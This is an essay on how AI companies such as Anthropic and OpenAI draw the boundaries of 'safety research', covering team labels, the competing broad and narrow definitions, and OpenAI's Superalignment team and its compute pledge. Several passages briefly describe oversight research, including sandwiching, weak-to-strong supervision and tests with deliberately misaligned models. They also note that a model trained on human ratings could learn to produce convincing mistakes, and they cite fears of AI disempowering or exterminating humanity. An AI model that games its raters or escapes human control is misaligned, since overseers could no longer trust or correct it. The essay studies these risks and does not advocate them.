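# How AI companies decide what counts as safety research

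## What boundary-work is, and where it shows in an AI company

Safety research at an AI company is research into how the company's systems could do harm and how to prevent it. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models, and all of them employ people to do this work. Some of these people test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Others measure whether it treats groups of people unfairly, stop users from abusing a chatbot, or look for training methods that make a model do what its developers intend. The companies sort these jobs under labels such as existential risk, catastrophic risk, responsible AI, trust and safety, security, and alignment. The labels overlap, companies use them differently, and researchers disagree about whether "AI safety" covers every harm or only catastrophes.

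Sociologists of science use the term "boundary-work" for the effort people put into marking what belongs to a field and what does not, usually with authority or resources at stake. In an AI company, whether a piece of work is labeled safety research can determine which team does it, whose budget pays for it, and whether the people doing it have any say over the release of a product. The label also affects how much safety research the company can claim to do.

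### Gieryn's three forms of boundary-work

Philosophers and sociologists had tried since the nineteenth century to find the features that set science apart from other intellectual activities. Auguste Comte pointed to reasoning and observation. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could in principle refute it, and Robert Merton pointed to social norms such as organized skepticism. By the early 1980s, critics had shown that these features also appear outside science or are often missing inside it, and some had dismissed the question as a pseudo-problem.

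Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, noticed that people separate science from non-science every day. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy. The US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn asked how scientists draw this line in practice and what they gain by it. He argued that they attribute selected characteristics to science, creating a social boundary that excludes some other activity. He described three goals that lead them to do this.

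One goal of boundary-work is to expand into territory that another profession holds. Gieryn's example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century and wanted public money and university places for science. He faced opposition from the Church and competition from engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs had persuaded many Britons that progress did not need scientists. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when arguing against the Church, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against the engineers. He needed the second description because ministers could respond to claims of usefulness by leaving industry to pay, as Gladstone often did. By 1914 public spending on civil research had reached 2 million pounds, an unprecedented 3.6 percent of civil expenditure. Gieryn thinks the rhetoric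 helped, though he cannot separate its effect from other changes in those decades.

Another goal of boundary-work is to expel rivals who claim to belong to the same field, which Gieryn calls "monopolization". In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe and other phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and much of the public took them for scientists. The city's anatomists replied that phrenology was too vague to test, had religious ambitions, and relied on popular opinion where only experts could judge. Combe answered that the experts had made up their minds beforehand and that people should look for themselves. But Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section for phrenology. Although the anatomists kept the phrenologists out, physiological psychology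 later adopted some phrenological ideas.

The last is the protection of autonomy. In 1982 officials in the Reagan administration wanted tighter controls on open publication because they worried it was helping the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that university research produces basic knowledge and very little of the know-how that goes into weapons, and that the leaks came from equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. The panel thus drew a firm line between basic and applied science when discussing regulation. It blurred that line when discussing funding, arguing in the same report that American technological leadership rests on basic research and hinting that the government should pay for more of it.

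Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both pure and applied, both theoretical and empirical, so its spokesmen can choose among true descriptions, and their interests help explain which one they choose. AI companies have a similar choice when a training method makes a model both safer and a better product. Calling such a method safety research may be accurate, but one can still ask why the company chose that description for that audience.

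The concept of boundary-work can be applied too broadly, because almost any statement about what a field covers could pass for an instance of it. A definition that changes with the audience or the resource at stake is better evidence. Gieryn's three cases illustrate boundary-work but do not test how often it succeeds. A sharp boundary is also not always desirable. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, reports research on scientists who advise regulators, in which blurring the line between science and politics led to more productive policy than the strict separation often recommended.

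### Shared words and separate practice

Boundary-work explains why people fight over a label better than it explains how people with different ideas of the label manage to work together under it. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) studies a natural history museum in Berkeley that depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and a wealthy patron. These groups cooperated without agreeing on what they were doing. They relied on what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, things "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but stable enough for everyone to recognize. For example, the collectors and the biologists used maps with the same outline of California, but the collectors' maps showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps showed ecological "life zones".

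In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star complained that people had reduced the concept of a boundary object to something that different groups interpret differently. The original idea also required the groups to work together and to move back and forth between a loose common version of the object and their own more exact versions. By that standard, a company's safety framework is a stronger candidate than the word "safety". The framework is a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Testers, executives and regulators can all work from this document while needing different things from it.

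A label may also have little to do with the work it describes. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organizations set up departments to satisfy laws, professions and public opinion, whether or not the departments improve the work. The expected structure brings legitimacy and resources. To protect that legitimacy, organizations avoid inspecting their own work too closely, and a gap opens between the formal structure and the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. In their examples, hospitals count treatments and try to ignore cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

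Meyer and Rowan expected to find decoupling, a gap between an organization's formal structure and its actual work, where output is hard to judge, as in research and development units. Safety research fits that description, since nobody can easily count the disasters that a team prevented. But decoupling has to be checked for at each company. Meyer and Rowan were clear that the staff of such departments often believe in the work and make it function behind the scenes. The gap can also run the other way, when people without a safety label do work that makes a model safer.

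### Six things managers can do with a label

Edinburgh's anatomists could keep the phrenologist George Combe out of lecture halls, but they could not reassign him, and he went on to lobby successfully for rehabilitation programs in prisons. Managers at an AI company have more direct power over the people whose work they classify. They can move a researcher to another team, cut a budget, and decide whether a team must approve a model before release. A label inside a company therefore comes with a particular manager, budget, and level of authority.

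Managers can do six things with such a label:

- define it, by stating which work it covers;
- rename it, which may or may not change the work;
- split it, so that two teams divide what one team did;
- merge it with others under one head;
- move it to another part of the company, with a different boss;
- dissolve it, and let its staff leave or spread out among other teams.

On March 11, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Anthropic Institute under its co-founder Jack Clark, as eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* reported. The institute merged three research teams: the Frontier Red Team, which attacks and stresses models to find out what they can do; the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI; and the Economic Research team. Anthropic said the institute would report candidly on what the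 company learns from building frontier systems. Having a co-founder in charge may give the three teams more influence inside the company. But a unit whose stated job is to inform the outside world may have less influence on how Anthropic trains its models. The announcement doesn't settle this because it describes how the teams are combined but not who can delay a release.

### Where outsiders can see it happen

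Most of this takes place inside private companies, and outsiders have to work from five kinds of trace.

Policy documents, such as safety frameworks and published commitments, contain the most careful definitions. They usually bind the company that writes them, and they record what it intends to do. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a company also has the most reason to look orderly in these documents.

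Organization charts would be better evidence, since they show who answers to whom. Companies seldom publish them, so outsiders piece them together from announcements like the one about the Anthropic Institute, which companies make when they have something they want to publicize.

Job advertisements show which skills a company is trying to hire and where it puts the role. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement is in the category "AI Research & Engineering", a name with no reference to safety. A single advertisement is weak evidence because it is partly a sales pitch and the company may never fill the post. Counting a large number of them is more useful.

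Publication pages show only the finished work that a company chose to release, and the labels on it are unreliable. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with two biomedical research institutes to speed up discovery, and filed the announcement under "Societal Impacts". Seven weeks later Anthropic's *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) appeared under "Science", a label that would have suited the partnerships better. The number of posts under each label also changes. Late in 2026, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page showed 51 posts for alignment and 25 for societal impacts, while its interpretability page, on a slightly different date, showed 50 and 30. Posts normally accumulate, but one of these counts fell whichever tally came first, so somebody probably relabelled or removed a few posts. Counting posts under each heading may therefore be a poor measure of a company's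 priorities.

Staff statements can provide details that an organization chart leaves out. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a member of that team describes it as a second line of defense that looks for holes in the company's own reports on capabilities and safeguards, and adds that it is "also a safety research team". A list of team names wouldn't show that the same people review the company's safety work and do their own research. However, staff have a stake in how their team looks. Former staff can speak more freely, but they only know the company as it was before they left.

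### A first look at Anthropic's research page

In November 2026 Anthropic listed seven research teams, each with a short description and its own page. Only some of the descriptions refer to safety.

| Team | What Anthropic says it does | Described in terms of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Works to understand the risks of models and keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless | Yes, mainly through "risks" and "harmless" |
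| Interpretability | Studies how language models work internally | Yes, as a foundation for AI safety |
| Frontier Red Team | Tests the limits of what models can do | Yes, in its mission statement |
| Societal Impacts | Studies how AI affects people, singly and together | No |
| Economics | Tracks effects on individuals, firms and economies | No |
| Science | Looks for ways AI can speed up scientific progress | No |
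| Engineering | Builds the systems that make Claude reliable and trustworthy | No, though "trustworthy" comes close |

The three teams with safety in their descriptions do quite different things. Alignment researchers train and test models and work on the ideal character for Claude as an assistant, which is as much a question about the product as about risk. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from the inside, to catch cases where its stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page gives the team's mission as speeding up "coordination around AI safety" by producing evidence of new risks and building early defenses, and lists its subjects as cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems.

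Among the other four, Anthropic's Science team is the clearest case of work outside safety. It aims to improve the models' core scientific abilities, so at least part of its work is capabilities research (research that helps AI systems do more). Anthropic presents the Economics team as a source of reliable data for workers, employers and policymakers.

Societal Impacts is harder to classify. Its own page covers people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, and the use of findings to improve products. But *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a general page about Anthropic, includes societal impacts analysis and policy, along with interpretability, under "safety research areas". This broader usage makes nearly all of the company's research sound like safety research. Gieryn looked for this kind of shift, but it could arise without any strategy if two people wrote the pages at different times.

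The list also changes quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed five teams. Science and Engineering were not among them, and Economics was still called Economic Research. The Frontier Red Team's subjects were then cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. By November, "national security" had replaced "biosecurity". On the team's blog, Anthropic still lists biosecurity under the general heading of national security, so the change doesn't show that the team stopped testing for biological weapons.

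Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, an older document written some time after July 2023, divides the company differently again. It lists six teams working on societal, safety and security risks: Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security, Societal Impacts, and Trust & Safety. Three of those names are missing from the 2026 research page. Their absence doesn't show that Anthropic dissolved the teams, because the page also leaves out groups that plainly exist. In July 2026, its entry for Societal Impacts mentioned working closely with a Safeguards team that had no entry.

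### Five test cases

Definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same pieces of work. Five ordinary examples are enough, one for each of the main labels.

The first is a study of how people can supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers who worry about existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) consider this a central problem. At Anthropic it would fall to the Alignment team, whose remit includes "evaluation and oversight". Most definitions of safety would include the study, but such systems may not exist yet, so it competes for staff with work on problems that customers already have.

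The next example is a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. This is the standard example of catastrophic risk, where the harm is very large but need not threaten the species. In 2023 Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* described the general method for such tests, in which experts with decades of experience first work out which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate it must be to do harm. The title puts the work under AI safety, but a government might equally call it national security, as the team now does on its blog.

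A study of bias in a hiring model belongs under responsible AI, the corporate label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The bias harms rejected applicants today, and no one expects it to cause a civilizational catastrophe. None of Anthropic's seven team descriptions mentions fairness or discrimination. The Societal Impacts team seems most likely to take on such a study, though the Economics team could too, because the subject is employment.

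Three groups could claim a study of how a chatbot answers users in a mental health crisis. It fits the work of trust and safety teams, which online platforms first set up to stop abuse of their products and harm to their users. Alignment researchers could claim it if the model makes things worse by telling people what they want to hear, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team could because it studies wellbeing. The case is useful because a person can die even though the number of people harmed is far below any threshold for catastrophe.

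The last is a training method that makes a model follow instructions better. This is almost by definition alignment, in the sense of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend, and it is also what paying customers want. One family of such methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anthropic lists it among its safety research areas. In an advertisement for a senior scientist to work on reward models, which learn to score those answers, Anthropic says the work should improve "both model capabilities and safety".

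## Two definitions of AI safety: preventing harm or preventing catastrophe

Some researchers use the term "AI safety" broadly, for all research that aims to prevent harm from AI, and others use it only for research that aims to prevent catastrophes, usually ones that future systems might cause. A study of bias in a hiring model is safety research only in the broad sense, so a company that funds such studies can truthfully report two different amounts of safety research.

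### The broad definition

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?*. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The harm can be of any size and occur at any time, so research on discrimination, privacy and misinformation counts, as does research on AI-assisted terrorism or on systems that escape human control.

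The definition still doesn't cover research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or on using AI to improve life, for instance through new forms of political representation. Because it depends on the researchers' aims, the same experiment could count as safety research in one team but not in another. That makes the definition hard for outsiders to apply to a company, since a company can state an aim much more easily than anyone can check it.

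Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice these researchers often use a different one. A group's *manifest* concept is the one its members believe they use, and its *operative* concept is the one that determines how they actually classify cases. The manifest concept appears in official definitions. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, concerned "unintended and harmful behavior" in general. The operative concept appears when researchers explain why the field exists or decide whom to include. The main reason that the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, gives for its existence is that powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilization has faced. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) lists as a selection bias that everyone interviewed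 for it was at least partly convinced that AI is an existential risk. Such examples show that the narrow usage is common, but they don't establish how common it is.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to defining the field by catastrophe and to treating it as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify a system's hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to lower the total risk. The broad definition already includes their goal of preventing harm, so the comparison adds something only if research must also use engineering methods to count as AI safety. Much technical work would meet that requirement, such as testing how a model performs on unfamiliar inputs. Philosophical arguments about whether intelligent systems would seek power would not, nor would proposals to license large models, though both aim to prevent harm.

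### The argument for it

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" ought to mean, given what people need the concept for. They want the concept to explain why the field's central research programs belong together and to help reduce the harm AI does.

On the first count, they argue that preventing harm is what the central programs have in common. Most of the technical programs experiment on existing models, using methods that have no special connection to catastrophe. A language model gives out bomb-making instructions and produces hate speech for the same reason, which is the text in its training data. Defining the field by catastrophe would therefore exclude much of its standard work, and defining it by engineering would exclude the theory. Any definition broader than preventing harm would include projects that have nothing to unify them.

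The practical argument has four steps:

1. A concept of AI safety affects harm indirectly, by guiding which projects get priority and which experts advise governments.
2. A research community organized around the broad definition would rank projects only by how much harm they can be expected to prevent.
3. A community organized around catastrophe or engineering would push some useful projects and experts aside in advance, whatever their merits.
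4. So the broad definition is likely to reduce harm the most.

They add that the narrow definition encourages gatekeeping. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, and only the team that added a claim about future systems would have its work counted as safety research.

The argument about what unifies the field is stronger than the practical argument. The practical argument relies mostly on step 2, which is close to true by definition, because a community that always picks the most effective projects will be the most effective. Whether calling all of this research "safety" would produce such a community is an empirical question, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence on it. Real managers also respond to pressure from customers, newspapers and lawsuits, which tends to concern harms that have already happened.

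They consider the worry that catastrophes would get less attention. They reply that research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would remain the top priority if it proved to be the best way of reducing harm, though they suspect it would not. A reader who expects that it would has a reason to want the automatic priority kept.

### The case for a narrow definition

Supporters of the narrow definition can argue that even an unlikely catastrophe may outweigh a common, lesser harm because of its scale. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths, before counting future generations. But the argument depends heavily on the probability, which nobody can measure.

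Neglect is another reason to give work on existential risk its own label. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization within it, rates problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed, who studies the people working on AI safety, recalls the early argument that everybody worked on ethics and nobody worked on existential risk. A separate label can protect funding for unfashionable work from people who would spend it on something more familiar. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

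Ahmed thinks this has since reversed. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that the view of artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most tasks) as the key to solving social problems now attracts far more funding than work on AI's everyday harms, though she gives no figures there. If she is right, the appeal to neglect now favors research on everyday harms, and neglect can shift too quickly to be a good basis for a permanent definition.

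Catastrophic risk also requires some different methods. Researchers can test a hiring tool on real applications, but they have no systems smarter than people to study. They therefore forecast what AI will be able to do and when, which *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes as a common feature of the field. They also build stand-ins for the future problem. In a design called sandwiching, someone with little knowledge of a subject supervises a model that knows more, and an expert who knows more than the model checks whether the supervision worked. Researchers hope that techniques that pass this test will also work where no such expert exists. The need for these methods supports having specialists in catastrophic risk, but the term "AI safety" doesn't need to be reserved for their work.

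The last worry is that a field covering every harm has no priorities. After the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, John Tasioulas, the director of an AI ethics institute at Oxford, said the declaration had stretched safety to "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) reports both comments as signs of strain in the field. Neither is quite an argument for the narrow definition. Tasioulas contrasted the declaration's long list with catastrophe and "threats to life and limb", which include many harms short of catastrophe.

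A definition doesn't have to set priorities. Medicine covers both colds and cancer, and doctors still decide whom to treat first. The worry about priorities is stronger inside a company, where a single safety budget may have to cover everything labeled safety. In the introduction to an interview about growing opposition to AI among unions, social conservatives and environmentalists, Qureshi reports that the safety community is split over whether such causes could distract from the biggest risks.

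### Hiring bias, pathogens and lane-keeping

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to particular cases. Two of the three cases here come from the earlier examples, and the third is lane-keeping software for cars.

| Research project | Prevents harm (broad) | Prevents catastrophe (narrow) | Branch of safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in a hiring model | Yes | No | Yes, if it uses engineering methods |
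| Whether a model helps someone make a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failures of lane-keeping software | Yes | No | Yes |

The hiring study is harder to classify than it appears in the table. A team that measures bias in order to remove it is clearly preventing harm, but one that helps rejected applicants understand and challenge a decision may not be, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat redress mainly as a question of justice. An employer would probably see both as part of the same project. Under the narrow definition, the study could count as safety research only if someone argued that its lessons apply to more dangerous systems.

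Everyone counts the pathogen test as safety research, but people who use the narrow definition can still disagree about how bad an outbreak must be, because some define safety by catastrophe and others by extinction.

Lane-keeping software uses a camera to find the edges of the lane and steers the car between them. If it misreads faded paint, the car can crash and kill a few people. An engineer would call this a safety problem, and the car industry has an international standard, ISO 26262, for such systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, classed both self-driving car crashes and discriminatory hiring algorithms as accidental harm. Yet surveys of AI safety research can leave this kind of work out. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) excluded papers on specific applications, such as safe AI for electrical grids, from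 its collection of AI safety research. The same rule would exclude most lane-keeping research.

That rule was a practical choice about what to collect, but it points to a mismatch between the broad definition and current usage. People who say "AI safety" often mean the safety of general-purpose models, and the definition isn't limited to those. Taken literally, it would put a frontier company in the same field as the engineers who design driver-assistance systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept this result because they are proposing how people should use the term.

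### How the meaning of safety crept

Lane-keeping is close to what Fearnley and Habli consider the original meaning of safety. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that concepts of harm tend to expand outward, to new kinds of thing, and downward, to milder versions. Bullying once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. The term later spread outward to workplaces and the internet, and downward to acts that were unintentional or happened only once.

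Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health here means death, injury and severe psychological damage. They find that safety in AI has expanded to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring and damage to democracy, and existential risk. It has also expanded to include less severe harms to emotional wellbeing, for instance when a chatbot leaves its users anxious or dependent. Their evidence consists of policy documents and research papers. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) included manipulation and systemic discrimination among the societal harms relevant to safety, and some researchers want safety tests for language models to include a mental health benchmark.

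Fearnley and Habli attribute the creep in the meaning of "safety" mainly to the technology. Older systems followed fixed rules in a single setting, such as a nuclear plant, whose ways of failing were well understood. AI systems can adapt, hold personal conversations and spread quickly across many industries, so they can cause harms that older systems could not. Fearnley and Habli also point to a greater sensitivity to risk and a particular concern for vulnerable users. More cautiously, they suggest that people may stretch the word when competing for resources and influence, which is close to what Gieryn called expansion.

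Fearnley and Habli classify extinction as a new kind of harm because existential risk also includes losing control over humanity's future and the ability to create anything of value. This seems odd, since killing everyone is plainly bad for human health. Whether extinction counts as new also depends on the starting point. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the phrase "AI safety" has had its catastrophic meaning since it was first used. If so, extinction is the original concern, and bias and wellbeing are the additions. Fearnley and Habli work from chosen examples and do not track how often each meaning appeared over time, so their paper doesn't show which history is right. But their paper does make it hard to present the narrow definition as the plain meaning of safety, because a safety engineer would start with harms such as crashes and burns.

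They take no position on whether the creep is good overall. The benefits they expect include developers having to say which harms they mean when they argue that a system is safe. The costs include factions within the field and the risk that the word "safety" could end up meaning very little.

### AI safety as an epistemic culture

The narrow meaning spread through a community that Ahmed and four colleagues describe in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (roughly, giving great moral weight to the far future) have merged into a single community with its own epistemic culture, meaning the practices a group uses to produce knowledge and decide what to believe.

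Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to these causes. The researchers looked at what his FTX Future Fund paid for. Some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to skip a semester of teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

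According to Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, the study covers four sites: career advising and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classifies the study as an ethnography, meaning it is based on observing a group's practices. The sites reinforce one another. Newcomers find the community's ideas through books and forums, and the 80,000 Hours job board directs them to employers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly. This makes the community fast and influential, but it can also leave everyone relying on the same assumptions.

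Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, and she portrays the members as varied. Some interviewees wore effective altruism merchandise while saying that they only liked the community.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the study's statement that AI safety practitioners want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" as evidence of the narrow usage. But the study starts from longtermist funding and career advice, so it will mostly find people who worry about the long term. Someone who tests industrial robots may never visit these forums. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, describes AI safety more loosely as a "space between fields", where researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies.

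### Whether there was a schism

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training frontier systems for at least six months. Researchers who worked on existing harms replied that the letter gave too much attention to speculative ones. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas write that the exchange brought wider attention to tensions between "two overlapping communities", AI ethics and AI safety. Other writers have called the division a schism.

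Critics of the word "schism" say it wrongly implies that these groups were once united. The linguist Emily M. Bender titled a 2023 post *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. In the Overthink interview, Ahmed makes the related point that people were studying biased hiring software and wrongful arrests based on face recognition for years before a community called itself AI safety, and that many of them don't describe their work as AI ethics either. She says that treating ethics as the opposite of safety "has never made sense to me".

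Roytburg and Miller (2025) use the word "schism" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, but their own history supports the objection. They trace the two fields to separate origins: AI safety to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on superintelligence, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and social studies of technology. Their analysis of conference papers shows that researchers mostly write with others from their own side, but the papers date from 2020 onward and so can't be used to tell whether the two sides were once united. "Overlapping communities" is a better description. It also fits people like Émile Torres, who told Hendrix about working on AI safety during ten years in the movement before turning to ethics and social justice.

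The disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics is about more than terminology. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" against AI safety, that a focus on unlikely future catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. They also describe a "scoping argument" against AI ethics, that demands such as justice or inclusion give engineers too little to implement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard part of the conflict as boundary-work over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics.

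The choice of word matters because it suggests a remedy. If one field broke in two, merging the halves would restore it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, as common sense, that AI labs stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. But if the two groups have always had different training and asked different questions, a merger may just give one manager the power to choose between them.

### What a company gains from an undefined word

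Governments also use "safety" in incompatible ways. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety matter, with SB 1047, a California bill aimed at mass casualties and very large financial damage. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. A model could satisfy one and fail the other. Wang considers safety a boundary object, Star and Griesemer's term for something that different groups share but interpret differently.

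A company benefits from leaving the definition of safety loose because both fixed definitions have drawbacks for it. Under the broad definition, a model that discriminates is a safety failure, even if it could never help anyone build a weapon. The narrow definition excludes much of the work that makes a product reliable and pleasant to use. A company that never chooses between them can count bias studies and abuse prevention when it describes how much it invests in safety, and talk about catastrophe when someone asks whether a model is safe to release.

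Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer talks about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe people who invoke the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. Which label is more respectable can also change. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a researcher recalls a colleague who said they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. A company that uses the labels flexibly can offer recruits whichever one they prefer.

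None of this proves that any company keeps the word "safety" vague on purpose. Teams can cooperate without agreeing on a definition, and a strict one written in 2020 might have left out harms that chatbots have since made familiar.

Companies define safety more exactly in their safety frameworks than in their general lists of research areas. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that concern about catastrophe shaped these frameworks, and that companies designed them internally, without consulting the communities affected. A looser list of safety research areas, like the one on Anthropic's general page, can also include societal impacts. A company can therefore count research on discrimination as safety research even if its framework contains no test for discrimination that could delay a release.

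## Existential risk and OpenAI's teams for superintelligence

The narrowest use of "AI safety" covers only existential risk, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team for superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), named both risks, warning that such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". If disempowered, people would survive but would no longer control their own future.

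Catastrophic risk is a matter of scale, and each company sets its own threshold. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic by almost any threshold but not existential, because humanity would recover. If AI systems took permanent control, that would be existential even if nobody died. In its framework for dangerous capabilities, first published in late 2023, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk to include existential risk. A company can therefore talk about catastrophic risk without either excluding extinction or mentioning it.

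OpenAI's public language has moved in that direction. In 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote that a superhuman AI might wipe out humanity simply by pursuing some other goal. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, from an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". When Farrow and Marantz asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative asked what they meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing." Thezvi concedes that "existential safety" isn't a standard term but thinks anyone at OpenAI should have understood it. At least one OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, still lists reducing "existential AI risk" as an aim of the work.

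### How "alignment" covers the extreme case

The Superalignment announcement mentioned extinction once, as a reason for doing the research. It did not mention extinction in its research question, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" Only the phrase "much smarter than humans" distinguishes this question from one about any chatbot.

OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited experts who had never worked on alignment. This wording probably made recruiting easier, because someone could take the job for its hard and interesting problem without having any view about extinction. One member more bluntly called the group the "notkilleveryoneism" team, according to Shapira in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

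One of the five test cases is research on how people can supervise systems smarter than themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model wrote a program too intricate for anyone to check, raters would reward whatever looked right, and the model could learn to make convincing mistakes. A company can accurately describe this as a way of losing control of a superintelligence or as a quality problem in its coding tool, and the experiments may be identical in either case.

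### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the Superalignment team. They gave themselves four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Leike said in a post that most of the existing alignment team had joined, as AIwire reported in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Superalignment was therefore partly a new name for an existing group, with a harder goal and more resources promised. About 25 members remained when the team closed, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

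The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to do the rest. Building the first such system safely would take three steps:

1. Find a way to train models on tasks that people struggle to judge. AI systems would help evaluate other AI systems, and researchers would study how models carry what people have taught them over to tasks nobody can supervise.
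2. Check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

OpenAI added in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This standard was demanding because the company could not declare success on its own.

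In December 2023, the team published experiments that tested the first step by having a weaker model control a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for the human supervisor and the stronger one for the superintelligence.

In the announcement, OpenAI also described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption and overreliance. That distinction became important when people asked what had happened to the promised computing power.

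### What the 20 percent pledge covered

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly on specialized chips, used to train and run models. Leike said at the time that the promised share was "not a small amount", and Farrow and Marantz wrote that it could be worth more than a billion dollars.

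OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would later acquire. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute a year at that point. The pledge would cover 20 units, which would be only 4 percent of the total if the company grew to 500 units a year. But many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

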